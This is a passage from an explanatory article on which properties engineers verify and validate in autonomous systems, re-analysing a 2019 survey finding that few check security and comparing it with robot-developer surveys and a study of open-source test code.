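# Which properties engineers verify and validate in autonomous systems, and why security is neglected

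## What does it mean to verify and validate an autonomous system?

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions towards a goal without direct human control. Common examples are driverless cars, inspection drones and planetary rovers. Before putting such a system to work, engineers look for evidence that it will behave acceptably. That evidence can concern its performance, correctness, robustness, safety or security. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey in which 83% of the 36 people who answered the question checked performance and 11% checked security. Engineers use several of these terms loosely, so the figures alone don't show exactly what those people checked.

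### Autonomous systems and their components

There is no generally agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, calls a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The system does not have to be intelligent. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without an operator, but the paper classes it as automated rather than autonomous, because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict every decision it makes.

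A hypothetical vehicle carries parcels between the shelves and the loading bay of a warehouse where people also work. A camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a neural network that engineers trained on labelled pictures. A planner picks the route and speed using hand-written rules. A supervisor in the office can halt the vehicle by radio with a remote emergency stop, and can release it again. The floor plan stays the same from day to day, but people behave unpredictably. They step out from behind shelving, kneel at the bottom rack, and carry boxes that hide their faces. This unpredictability is why the vehicle counts as autonomous.

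An autonomous component is the part of a system that provides an autonomous function, such as perception, planning or fault diagnosis. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues divide the work of these components into four tasks: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. In the delivery vehicle, these tasks roughly correspond to the camera, detector, planner and motor controller. The emergency stop is not an autonomous component, because a person operates it, but it is still part of the system and may be the part that most interests an attacker.

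The detector is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The planner is a model-based component, which engineers built from an explicit model or rules, sometimes with code generated from the model. Respondents to the 2019 survey described 58 autonomous components, of which 35% used rule-based methods and 12% used machine learning. Those shares may well have shifted since, and the researchers are repeating the survey partly to find out.

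When the planner takes a wrong turn, an engineer can find the rule responsible. The detector is harder to check because no line of its code describes a person. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research workshop, describes the choice between the two kinds as a compromise, in which explicit reasoning is easier to inspect and verify while learned components scale better. It gives the example of a driverless car that detects a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. It is hard to say which requirement the network broke, since its engineers wanted it to find people and the advertisement showed one.

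### Two different questions

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users and surroundings need. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) gives the distinction in the form engineers usually learn: they validate that they have built the right system and verify that they have built it correctly.

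A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the requirement says that the delivery vehicle must stop at least two metres short of any standing person in its path. In trials, the vehicle stops at 2.3 metres every time, so it passes verification. Then someone observes the night shift and notices that people do much of their work kneeling. The requirement covers only standing people, so it is wrong for this building, and more trials against it would not have revealed the problem.

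Even a well-chosen requirement often needs translating before anyone can verify it. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a road vehicle shall have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Checking that directly would mean putting an unverified system into service to collect the data. In the warehouse, a fleet of 100 vehicles running 20 hours a day logs 2,000 hours daily. To show a rate below one per million with 95% confidence, it would need about three million accident-free hours, which would take roughly four years. Engineers therefore break the target into requirements on the parts. An instruction such as stopping ten feet from a pedestrian becomes separate requirements on how the system perceives the pedestrian, what it decides, and how it executes the decision. These are stated in different terms, and Leahy and colleagues regard the step from verified parts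 back to a claim about the whole vehicle as an open research problem.

### The five properties

For the delivery vehicle, each property yields a requirement that somebody could check. The numbers are invented.

| Property | Requirement | Check | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: how well and how fast the system does its task | The vehicle completes 40 deliveries an hour | Timed runs in simulation, then on the floor | 31 deliveries an hour |
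| Correctness: agreement between the system's behaviour and its specification | The planner never sends the vehicle the wrong way down a one-way aisle | Model checking of the planner's rules | A sequence of legal moves that ends in the wrong direction |
| Robustness: acceptable behaviour under unusual, noisy or invalid inputs and conditions | If the camera picture freezes or blurs, the vehicle slows down and stops | Simulated camera faults | The vehicle drives on at full speed with a frozen picture |
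| Safety: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment | The vehicle stops at least two metres short of a person, whether standing or kneeling | Trials with dummies in the aisles | A stop at 1.4 metres, or a collision |
| Security: resistance to deliberate attack on the system's data, control or availability | The vehicle rejects forged stop and start commands | Penetration test over the warehouse radio network | The vehicle halts or moves off when the tester tells it to |

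The properties in the table overlap, especially correctness and safety. This is partly because specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, define "safety" differently. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) treats safety as a class of correctness property which requires that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. By this definition, the one-way rule is a safety property even if breaking it would hurt nobody, and so is a ban on a program writing past the end of its memory. In the everyday sense, safety and correctness differ. A vehicle can obey its whole specification and still injure someone because the specification left out people on their knees. A vehicle that never leaves its charging station is safe, but it fails every liveness and performance requirement.

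People most easily confuse robustness with security. Farrell and colleagues even define security as being robust against cyber attacks. But robustness concerns conditions that arise by chance, while security concerns conditions that someone chooses. The difference matters for the emergency stop. Radio interference garbles messages, so the engineers attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the vehicle discards any message whose checksum does not match. Noise almost never produces a message with a matching checksum, but an attacker who knows the formula can compute the right one for any command she forges. The checksum therefore makes the radio link robust to interference without making it secure. Security requires something the attacker lacks, such as a secret key, and some protection against her recording a genuine command and replaying it later.

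An attack can cause a property other than security to fail. A forged stop command prevents deliveries. A forged start command, sent while a mechanic has his arm under the chassis, injures him even if the detector and the brakes both work perfectly. The safety trials with dummies would not have revealed this risk.

### The main techniques

Araujo and colleagues reviewed 195 studies of testing for robots and autonomous systems, and divided the techniques into those that examine a model of the system and those that examine the actual implementation. Only 20 of the studies included a trial in an industrial setting, so the publication of a technique is weak evidence that it works on a commercial product.

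Review, the oldest method, means reading the requirements, models and code without running anything. It can address all five properties, but only as far as the reviewers know what to look for. A reviewer with a security background would probably notice in minutes that the emergency stop has no key, but one hired for knowledge of motor control might never think of it.

Unit testing runs one piece of software on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. Integration testing does the same for connected pieces, which often have faults where they connect. Both are suited to checking correctness, and with invalid inputs they can check robustness too. They can also measure response times and confirm that the vehicle rejects a forged command of a kind the tester has already thought of. These tests suit the planner better than the detector, because the detector's expected output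 is a human label on an image, and no set of labeled images can cover every possible scene.

In simulation, engineers run a digital copy of the system in a digital copy of its surroundings. They use it to examine performance, robustness and safety, especially where a failed real-world trial would hurt someone. Its weakness is that the copies don't fully match the originals. In one case that Farrell and colleagues describe, researchers checked 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, and the limits of the physical hardware affected some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

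Model checking is a form of formal verification in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and tests each against a stated property. If the property fails, the program returns the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Model checking is a natural way to check that a rule-based planner is correct. It can also check safety where engineers can express the danger as a forbidden state, and probabilistic versions can estimate measures of performance. It can address security too, provided that the model includes an attacker who may send any message at any moment. The number of states multiplies with each vehicle added. With 200 floor squares, four headings and five operating modes, one delivery vehicle has 4,000 states, two have 16 million combinations and three have 64 billion. Engineers therefore simplify their models, and a result holds for the real system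 only to the extent that the simplified model represents it accurately. Related methods try to prove that a neural network's output has a given property over a whole range of inputs. Farrell and colleagues report progress on networks in isolation but say that turning those results into guarantees about a whole system is an open problem.

Runtime monitoring checks the system while it runs. In a simulated warehouse used for a robotics competition, researchers used a monitor to compare the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator with limits drawn from safety standards. Monitors can cover any property that engineers can express as a condition on what the system measures, including response times, sensor faults and safe distances. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself determine whether the vehicle should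 brake earlier, keep to easier routes or stop altogether. Monitors are also only partly useful for security, because they may flag a burst of strange commands, but a single well-formed forged command looks like any other.

In penetration testing, people attack the system with the owner's permission, using the methods of a real intruder. For the delivery vehicle, a tester might join the warehouse network, record the supervisor's commands and try to imitate them. This is the only one of the six techniques designed solely for security, although its findings often concern safety. A successful break-in proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attempt proves much less, since the next intruder may be more skilled or have more time. The quality measures that Araujo and colleagues collected from their 195 studies include collisions, deviation from the intended path, fuel consumption and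 battery life, but no measure of resistance to attack.

### Hazards, threats and the assurance case

Engineers use hazard analysis to decide which safety properties to check, and threat analysis to decide which security properties to check. Hazard analysis is a structured search for how a system could cause harm. It starts from the harm, such as a vehicle striking a worker, and works back to causes such as a missed detection, worn brakes or a stop command that never arrives. In threat analysis, engineers search in a structured way for who could attack the system, by what route and with what effect. They start from possible attackers, such as a dismissed employee who still has the network password or a thief who wants the vehicle to carry a pallet to the wrong door.

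Hazard analysis and threat analysis can cover the same event. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines. Its engineers' hazard analysis covered collisions, flight too close to surfaces and, at worst, fire or explosion. They made the drone return to base automatically after failures such as loss of signal. In a threat analysis, they would also ask who might jam the signal on purpose and whether that person could predict the drone's route home.

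An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. For the delivery vehicle, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for staff in this particular warehouse. Narrower claims about the detector, the planner and the emergency stop support the top claim, each with its own test results or proofs. Leahy and colleagues see the rise of assurance cases as a move away from showing that a system complied with an all-purpose standard. Assurance cases also make assumptions explicit. For example, the vehicle's safety argument would have to state that only the supervisor can release a stopped vehicle. Evidence for that claim has to come from work on security, because trials with dummies don't test it. Engineers use the term co-assurance for assuring safety and security so that the findings of each inform the other.

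### Does every system need every property?

Some autonomous systems need more checking than others. At Farrell and colleagues' five-day workshop in June 2024, 30 participants worked from 11 case studies. One sub-group scored, from 0 to 5, how much each case might need checking for each of a list of properties. Fully autonomous cars had a high need for checking on every property, since they operate among people in fairly open surroundings. A firefighting drone and a factory robot needed much less overall, which the group attributed to their constrained environments and limited range of actions. The delivery vehicle would presumably fall somewhere in between.

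The group call the scores their own subjective assessment and offer them as an illustration of how to compare systems. Their list also differs from the five properties here. It includes safety, security, liveness, fairness and a broad class of social, legal and ethical properties, but omits performance, correctness and robustness. The scores therefore cannot be used to rank security against performance. They do show that specialists in the field, when given a list of properties, include security among those a system may need.

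When Farrell and colleagues describe the actual engineering, however, they list no cyber attacks among the hazards for the 11 cases, even for a French Army exercise in which crews must advance without being detected. The hazards they do list range from misdiagnosis to unsafe handling near radioactive material, and the techniques do not include penetration testing. They acknowledge that their discussions focused on safety, and write that security, ethics and performance will also need standards and assurance arguments.

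## How often do engineers check each property?

Katerina Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues at West Virginia University and two NASA centres collected the answers between 25 April and 20 June 2019 and published them in June 2025. NASA funded the work. The researchers wanted to know how people actually build autonomous systems, which companies tend not to disclose. An online bibliography of Goseva-Popstojanova, the lead author, lists the paper as a preprint, a paper released without waiting for outside review.

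### Who answered

Nobody keeps a register of the engineers who build autonomous systems, so the researchers could not sample them at random. They emailed their own academic and industrial contacts, posted to mailing lists and online forums, advertised at conferences, and wrote to more than 300 people who had published papers on autonomy. This is convenience sampling, or snowball sampling when recipients pass the invitation on. It is cheap and often the only option, but respondents tend to resemble the people who invited them.

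The survey seems to have drawn heavily on people in the space industry. Of the 99 people who named their industry, 40% worked in space, 16% in aviation, 13% in the military and 9% in the car industry, so few can have worked in factories, farms or warehouses. A standard from NASA or its Jet Propulsion Laboratory appeared in 37% of the answers about coding standards.

Car engineers had made up 33% of respondents to the team's previous survey, on model-based engineering. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest that secrecy rules kept them out of the new one. The invitations may also explain some of the fall in their share, because one message to the right mailing list can change the make-up of a sample this small. For the earlier survey, Goseva-Popstojanova, Kahsai and Knudson posted a call on an automotive mailing list in 2016 and asked readers to forward it to every colleague with experience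 of the subject.

Of the 129 people who started the questionnaire, 110 got past the opening questions. They qualified if they had worked on autonomous systems or had used model-based software engineering, so someone who had modelled an ordinary flight controller with no autonomy could take part. Only 38 people described an autonomous component. The rest could still answer the question about properties, and the researchers do not separate the two groups. When asked whether they had specifically checked the autonomous functions, 22% of the 32 people who answered chose "not applicable", which suggests that some had none to check.

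Respondents could skip questions, and fewer people answered the later ones. The question on properties came near the end, and 36 people answered it. The 11% figure for security is therefore based on only a third of the people who started the questionnaire.

The printed breakdown of the 58 components doesn't match the reported totals. It lists 28 people with one component, six with two, two with three, two with four and two with eight, which makes 40 people and 70 components instead of 38 and 58. The totals would match if only one person described four components and only one described eight.

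The 12% for machine learning is probably a share of all the methods respondents selected. They could select several methods for each component, and no whole number out of 58 gives the 35% that the researchers report for rule-based methods. If the average component used two methods, 12% of the selections could represent nearly a quarter of the components. Even so, rule-based components like the delivery vehicle's planner are far more common in the sample than machine learning components like its pedestrian detector. Most of these systems also ran on their own hardware, and only 6% of 69 respondents used the cloud or a remote server while the system was operating.

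### The results

Respondents could tick as many of the five properties as applied. The researchers published only percentages, but each percentage matches only one possible count out of 36. The intervals in the last column are calculated from those counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Property | Share who checked it | People, out of 36 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 83% | 30 | 68 to 92% |
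| Correctness | 78% | 28 | 62 to 88% |
| Robustness | 61% | 22 | 45 to 75% |
| Safety | 56% | 20 | 40 to 70% |
| Security | 11% | 4 | 4 to 25% |

The four people who checked security had checked all the other properties as well.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues report in their results and summary table that 11% of respondents checked security, but in their recommendations they write that only 4% did. The lower figure cannot be a share of the 36 people who answered the question, because one person would be 3% and two would be 6%. The researchers do not explain it. Someone may have printed the count, four, as a percentage, or may have divided four by the 104 ticks that the five properties received altogether or by the 110 people who entered the survey, both of which give 4%. All three explanations assume that four people checked security, so 11% is the right figure for those who answered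 the question.

The paper's closing pages contain other errors, though none affect the counts in the table above. The summary table gives 6% as the share of respondents who verified their models, but in the results 6% is the share who did not. The recommendations also misreport 38% of components as 37% of respondents.

### How much of the gap could be luck?

A different group of 36 engineers would have given somewhat different percentages. A confidence interval gives a range of true percentages compatible with the answers, assuming the only source of error is chance in who answered.

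The Wilson interval is a version that works reasonably well for small samples. Suppose that 25% of all such engineers checked security. Random groups of 36 would then contain nine of them on average, and a group with only four would be about as low as ordinary luck goes. Now suppose that the true share were 4%. The average group would contain one or two, and four would be about as high as ordinary luck goes. The interval consists of every true share, p, that puts the observed 11.1% within ordinary luck:

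|0.111 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/36)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's share and the true one. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Solving for p gives limits of 4.4% and 25.3%. The simpler textbook formula uses the observed share instead of p under the square root and gives 1% to 21%, but it is unreliable when counts are small. If none of the 36 respondents had ticked security, it would have given an interval of zero width, wrongly implying certainty that no engineer checks security.

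The intervals for safety and security do not overlap. Comparing them wastes information, though, because the same people answered for both properties. The exact McNemar test uses the pairing. Since everyone who checked security also checked safety, the 36 people divide as follows:

| | Checked security | Did not check security |
|---|---|---|
| Checked safety | 4 | 16 |
| Did not check safety | 0 | 16 |

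Sixteen people checked exactly one of the two properties, and all of them chose safety. The other 20 checked both or neither, so they give no information about which property engineers check more often. If engineers were equally likely to favour either property, the probability of all 16 choosing the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^16, or about 0.00003 (one in 33,000). The factor of two counts both possible outcomes, all safety and all security.

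Security compares even worse with the other properties. Eighteen people checked robustness but not security, 24 checked correctness but not security, and 26 checked performance but not security. Nobody checked security without also checking these three properties.

The order of the other four properties is much less certain. Two more people ticked robustness than safety, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large at least half the time, regardless of how many people ticked both. The same is true of the gap between performance and correctness. Ten more people ticked performance than safety, which is a stronger result, but its p-value could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.05 depending on how many people ticked both, and the researchers do not publish that number. The survey therefore gives weaker support for the claim that engineers put performance before safety than for the low figure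 on security.

### Why a small p-value is not enough

These calculations treat the 36 respondents as a random sample of the engineers in question, which they were not. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a result, but it doesn't rule out bias in who was recruited. Suppose half of all projects test their security, but give the job to specialists who are never invited to surveys about autonomy. The researchers would hear mostly from people who leave the security box blank. If they then invited a hundred times as many people by the same routes, they might get 400 ticks from 3,600 answers. The interval would shrink to between 10 and 12% and the p-value would be extremely small, but the estimate would still be far below the true 50%.

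Of the 110 people who entered the survey, 74 skipped this question, so the share of entrants who checked security could be anywhere from 4%, if none of those 74 did, to 71%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable. For half of the entrants to have checked security, 51 of the 74 (69%) would have to have done so, compared with 11% of the people who answered. It is hard to see why dropping out would be so closely tied to checking security, so drop-out alone probably does not explain the low figure. This range doesn't account for people who never opened the questionnaire, who could differ more.

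The 11% figure could be too low. If secrecy rules kept car engineers away, as the researchers suspect, similar rules may have kept away the people whose projects take security most seriously. The figure could also be too high, because people who volunteer to answer questions about good practice may follow more of it than their colleagues do, or claim to. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may exaggerate, and rely on anonymity to limit this.

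They also argue that memory lapses cancel out across more than 100 respondents, but only 36 people answered this question. A larger sample tends to cancel out errors in different directions, but not errors that everyone makes in the same direction, such as overlooking another department's work.

Colleagues forward invitations to one another, so several respondents may have described the same project, and their anonymity makes this impossible to check. The intervals and the McNemar test both treat the 36 respondents as independent. In the worst case, all four security ticks come from one team, and the survey would contain only one project that checked security.

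The researchers do not claim that their results hold for all autonomous systems. However, they go too far when they write that drawing on experts from different industries and regions ensures a representative population. Variety among the respondents is useful, but it does not make each group's share of the sample match its share of the profession.

### What does a tick mean?

A tick records that someone checked a property, but not how thoroughly or how well. For the delivery vehicle, an engineer could tick security after confirming that the supervisor's control page requires a password, or after spending three weeks trying to forge emergency-stop commands. The question also combined verification and validation, so a tick for safety could mean that the vehicle passed its stopping tests, or that someone had asked whether those tests suited a warehouse where people kneel.

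The researchers say they gave respondents definitions of the terms, but their paper does not define the five properties. Respondents may have classified the same work differently where the properties overlap. An engineer who sent many malformed messages over the radio link might have selected robustness, although a security team would also be interested in that test.

A blank box is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nobody checked the property, that the respondent didn't know, or that another team did the work. The researchers did not ask why people left boxes blank, so the reasons are unknown.

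The answers on safety suggest that another team may have checked properties that respondents left unticked. Respondents rated the worst effect of a failure on the scale in DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Of the 97 who answered, 26% chose catastrophic, 19% hazardous and 39% major. If the 36 who answered the question on properties resembled those 97, about 30 of them worked on systems whose failure could have at least major effects, yet only 20 ticked safety. Large space and aviation projects often have a separate safety office, and a designer outside it might well leave the box blank. NASA, for example, has a facility for independent verification and validation. It is also possible that ten or more respondents worked on such systems without anyone checking their safety.

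If some engineers left the safety box blank because other people check safety, some probably left the security box blank for the same reason. The 34 people who gave their roles worked mainly in design (21) and research (17), with 12 or 13 each in modelling, programming, integration, testing and project management. The roles mentioned under "other" include a certification role and an independent analyst, but no security specialist. In the warehouse, the IT department might run the radio network and commission a penetration test every year without the vehicle's engineers knowing, so the engineers would leave the security box blank in good faith.

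Security work also appears in the answers about certification. Of 41 respondents, 24% said their system had gone through certification, and the standards they named included a Security Technical Implementation Guide. These guides, which the US Department of Defense uses, list settings that make a computer or program harder to break into, such as which services to switch off. So at least one respondent regarded a security check as part of certification. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues do not report whether that person also ticked security. The 11% figure leaves out some security work if they didn't. If they did, one of the four ticks may refer to a check of computer settings, which would not reveal whether an attacker could forge a stop command for the delivery vehicle.

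A tick also doesn't show which part of the system the engineer checked. An engineer could tick all five properties based on tests that didn't cover the planner or the detector. Of 32 respondents, 56% had specifically checked the autonomous functions, 22% had not, and 22% answered "not applicable".

Reused parts got even less attention. Only 19% of respondents had specifically checked the code, models or data they reused, and 56% had not. A quarter reported bugs that came from reuse. The researchers draw a general lesson about quality, but reuse also affects security. If the delivery vehicle's radio software comes from a widely used library, an attacker who finds a weakness in the library can exploit it in every product that contains it, and the vehicle's engineers may never have checked the library themselves.

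### Percentages that do not combine

Even together, these figures do not show how many dangerous systems engineers leave open to attack. The 45% for catastrophic or hazardous failures is a share of 97 people, the 24% for certification a share of 41, the 56% for autonomous functions a share of 32 and the 11% for security a share of 36. The researchers publish no breakdown of one answer by another, so the four people who checked security may have worked on the most dangerous systems in the sample or the least dangerous.

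Some of the stated numbers of respondents are wrong. The researchers give 33 for the question on reused parts, but the reported shares of 19%, 56% and 25% fit 32 people (six, 18 and eight), not 33. They give 41 for both questions on certification, but no whole number out of 41 comes to 26%, the share who said that their autonomous components belonged to a certified system. Some people presumably skipped that question, which would also explain how the figure can be higher than the 24% for certified systems.

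The percentages for methods need more caution. According to the paper, 20% of respondents checked autonomous components by simulation, 19% by unit and integration testing, 18% by manual review and 3% by automated analysis of models. But only 34 people answered. Six out of 34 is 18% and seven is 21%, so neither 20% nor 19% can be a share of respondents. Each person could choose several methods, and the figures look like shares of all the choices made. If each person chose three methods on average, there were about 100 choices, so about 20 people used simulation, well over half. The printed 20% is therefore probably far too low as a share of respondents.

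The question on properties does not have this problem, because its five percentages add up to 289% and so cannot be shares of all ticks.

### Two versions and a promised repeat

NASA's document archive holds a second version of the paper, in which Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues report the same results for the five properties, including the mismatch between 11% and 4%, so it offers no independent check. The two versions differ most clearly on the length of the questionnaire, which had 122 questions according to the NASA version and 48 according to the other. The researchers repeated one set of questions for each autonomous component, up to ten times, so one count may include the repeats. Either way, a respondent with several components would have faced a long form before reaching the question on properties, which may be one reason so few answered it.

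The NASA version also says that rule-based methods "still dominate" the development of autonomy. The other version's wording is safer because it says only that they dominated at the time of the survey.

In the NASA version, the researchers say they will compare the answers from their repeat survey with the old ones and revisit their recommendations. No results from the repeat appear to be public as of October 2026. A repeat of the same size could miss a large change in how many engineers check security. If another 36 people answer the question on properties, at least 12 would have to tick security for Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small groups, to give a p-value below 0.05. If 11 ticked it, the share would have nearly tripled, from 11% to 31%, but luck would still be a plausible explanation.

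## Do other surveys and real test code show the same gap?

Other evidence, from robot developers and published code, also shows little checking of security. But these sources don't count safety checks separately, so they can't confirm the 2019 finding by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues that far more engineers checked safety than security. Surveys of car software developers do compare the two, but they measure which one people worry about more.

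A source may measure the checks engineers have done, the concern they express or the research academics publish, and these can differ widely. The delivery vehicle's engineers might worry a great deal about forged stop commands but never try to forge one. A university group might publish a good method for forging them that the engineers have never heard of.

### Robot developers

Many robot builders use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of software that passes messages between a robot's parts. In the delivery vehicle, it could carry the detector's findings to the planner and the planner's instructions to the motors. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports a security survey he ran on the ROS community's forum in 2019. Of the 52 respondents, 30% worked at universities, 18% at software vendors and 14% at robot manufacturers. Half had used ROS for at least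 five years.

Only 26% reported checking their security through network assessments or audits, and 36% used defences designed for robots. For example, giving the emergency stop a secret key is a defence, and trying to forge a command without the key is a check. Most of the protective effort went into firewalls and into dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another. Those measures would do little to stop a dismissed warehouse employee who still has the password to the vehicle's network.

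The sample is small. The reported 26% fits 13 people out of 50, or 14 out of 52 if Mayoral-Vilches dropped the decimals instead of rounding. Either way, the 95% Wilson interval is about 16% to 40%. Fisher's exact test comparing 14 of 52 with four of 36 in the other 2019 survey gives a p-value of about 0.11. Chance could therefore explain the difference between 26% and 11%, even before allowing for the surveys' different questions.

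The 26% probably overstates how many people had tested a robot's security. Mayoral-Vilches announced the survey as one about security, which tends to attract people already interested in it. A network assessment may also leave the robot itself untested. In the warehouse, an assessor could confirm, without sending the vehicle any commands, that outsiders cannot get onto the radio network. University researchers may have lowered the figure, since a laboratory prototype seldom needs an audit.

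Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in the subject. A grant to Alias Robotics, a robot security company, paid for part of his research, and he thanks two colleagues for running the company's daily affairs while he worked on it. Such a company benefits if robots look badly protected and customers look ready to pay. That is a reason to be careful with his interpretation of the answers, but not to dismiss the answers themselves. In the same survey, 73% said they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and 26% said they had invested. Mayoral-Vilches takes the difference as a sign that security work will grow. However, people who volunteer for a security survey will readily agree that there should be more security, and agreeing doesn't commit them to spending money on it.

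He also surveyed three other groups, mostly about their opinions:

- In 2020, 11 people who use PX4, open-source flight control software for drones, answered a similar survey. Nine were willing to invest in security. Ten put its value at 100 dollars a year or more, which would hardly buy a day of penetration testing.
- At a conference for industrial users of ROS in December 2020, 93% of 28 people thought that their robots could be hacked. The measures they took again concentrated on the edge of the network.
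- At the European Robotics Forum in 2020, 86% of those who voted said that robot vendors or the integrators who install robots should answer for damage from a cyber incident. The platform did not record how many people voted.

The industrial group is the most similar to the delivery vehicle's engineers. Almost all of its members believed that an attack was possible, so low awareness cannot have held back security work, at least in that group.

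Only 9% of respondents in the ROS survey had witnessed a cyber attack, and only three of the 11 in the PX4 survey had seen a security issue. Mayoral-Vilches treats the two answers as equivalent, but a security issue can be a flaw that nobody has exploited.

His thesis also contains evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers. He used a public database of robot vulnerabilities to count how many days manufacturers took to repair a flaw after it was disclosed. ABB, a maker of industrial robots, fixed one flaw in 14 days but took more than four years on average. Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, whose products include driverless carts much like the delivery vehicle, had left some flaws unrepaired for over a year. The database comes from Mayoral-Vilches's own research group, which chose which robots to attack, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. It also measures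 how manufacturers respond to flaws that somebody else has found, and a company that tests thoroughly before release could still be slow to repair what it missed.

### Tests in published code

Test code is more direct evidence of what engineers check than survey answers are, because anyone can read it. In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) read the tests of 11 open-source projects that use machine learning and classified each test by the property it checked.

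The researchers started with 29,972 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept the 500 with the most stars, which are users' marks of approval. Of those, 138 contained a trained model and met the study's conditions on tests, age and releases. Keeping only those with tests in Python or C/C++ left 11. They then drew a random sample of 1,588 test cases, each grouping the tests for one function or part of the program. Six people with experience of machine learning and testing labelled the test cases.

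Only one of the 11 projects, Apollo, drives a vehicle. It is an open-source platform for autonomous cars and contains 28 trained models. The researchers found 439 test cases in version 6.0.0 and sampled 207 of them. Another project, NanoDet, detects objects in images, much like the delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector. The rest include a voice assistant, a program that files scanned documents, a tool for investors and a system for composing music.

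Five of the 11 projects had tests for security and privacy. These made up 6.5% of the tests in the document program Paperless-ng, 1.6% in Apollo, 1.4% in NuPIC (a platform modelled on the human brain), 0.4% in the voice assistant Mycroft and 0.3% in the drug-discovery system DeepChem. The other six, including NanoDet, had none. Tests of correctness and of consistency, which means getting the same result from the same input, dominated in every type of project.

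Apollo's 1.6% is a better guide to autonomous vehicles than the 2% that Openja and colleagues report for vision systems as a group. That group includes Paperless-ng, which stores people's private documents, so its developers have an obvious reason to test access to them. The group figures are also unreliable. In the abstract, Openja and colleagues give 0.9% for application platforms and 0.5% for language systems, but elsewhere they give 2% and 1%. The 2% for application platforms cannot be right, because no project in that group exceeds 1.4%.

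Readers cannot work out how many security tests the researchers found, even from Apollo's figure. If it were a share of the 207 sampled test cases, it would come to about three, but DeepChem's 0.3% of 263 cases would then be less than one. Openja and colleagues presumably divided by something larger than the number of test cases, such as the number of individual tests or labels, since one test can check several properties.

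The security tests in Apollo covered access to data, checking, for example, that a user could fetch only the data allocated to a particular channel. The researchers also describe a test that checks an encryption function and confirms that the data match at both ends of a connection. Both kinds of test are useful, but they confirm that a defence works as designed, without an attacker trying to get round it. If the delivery vehicle encrypted its stop commands, such a test would show that the vehicle could read a genuine command, but not what would happen if someone recorded that command and played it back.

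Across the 11 projects, most tests labelled security or privacy covered the collection, cleaning and preparation of data, and none covered the training, evaluation or deployment of a model. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean testing the security of the stored training pictures but not of the finished detector or its installation on the vehicle.

#### Why data poisoning looks well tested

In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false. Openja and colleagues count data poisoning as a separate property and list it among the few that over 90% of the projects consistently tested. This appears to contradict the low figure for security.

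The contradiction comes from the label. The researchers' text describes a malicious tactic, but the examples in their list of properties concern robustness to errors in the training data and don't mention anyone putting them there. Most of these tests therefore seem to check robustness, which is tested far more often. The examples for another attack, adversarial perturbation, have the same problem. In that attack, someone makes small changes to an input to fool the model, but the examples cover invalid, random and noisy inputs.

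The difference matters because an attacker can concentrate wrong labels on one kind of picture, whereas accidental errors are spread across all of them. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector learns from 10,000 pictures, of which 200 show people kneeling. If 1% of all labels are wrong by accident, about two of the kneeling people will be mislabelled, and the detector will probably still learn to recognise kneeling people. An attacker who changed the same number of labels, 100, could label half of the kneeling people as shelving. The detector might then miss a kneeling mechanic even after scoring well on a test of random errors.

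Tests relevant to security can also be classified under other properties. In one Apollo test, the software receives two radar readings 0.7 seconds apart and must keep only one object, discarding the outdated one. Openja and colleagues classify this as a test of timeliness. A similar rule for stop commands would help against an attacker who replays an old recorded command, as long as the attacker could not change its timestamp.

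#### Tests are not the same as ticks

Apollo's 1.6% is a share of tests, while the 11% from the 2019 survey is a share of people, so comparing them doesn't show that real practice is worse than engineers report. An engineer who wrote one security test and 99 others could honestly tick security. If one engineer who knew all the tests answered for each of the 11 projects, five would tick security, or 45%, which is about four times the survey's figure.

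The share of tests that check a property is also a poor measure of the effort spent on it. Checking a formula takes a few lines of code, and a project can have hundreds of such tests. One of Apollo's correctness tests confirms that the software gets 11 when it calculates 1 + 2x² + 3x³ + 5x⁵ for x = 1. A good attempt to break into a car may take weeks and leave no test file. Openja and colleagues found test files by looking for the word "test" at the beginning or end of their names, so their count would miss penetration tests, threat analyses and any work that companies keep private. A company that builds a car on Apollo may do much more security testing than appears in the public code.

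Safety is not among the 17 properties either. Some of Apollo's tests surely matter for safety, since a car that tracks objects correctly is less likely to hit them, but the researchers classified them under other names. They found that security tests are scarce compared with correctness tests, which is consistent with the 2019 survey. Some other properties are tested even less. Fairness accounts for only 0.5% of Apollo's tests, even though the researchers counted checks on how well a model handles new data as fairness tests.

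### What car software developers worry about

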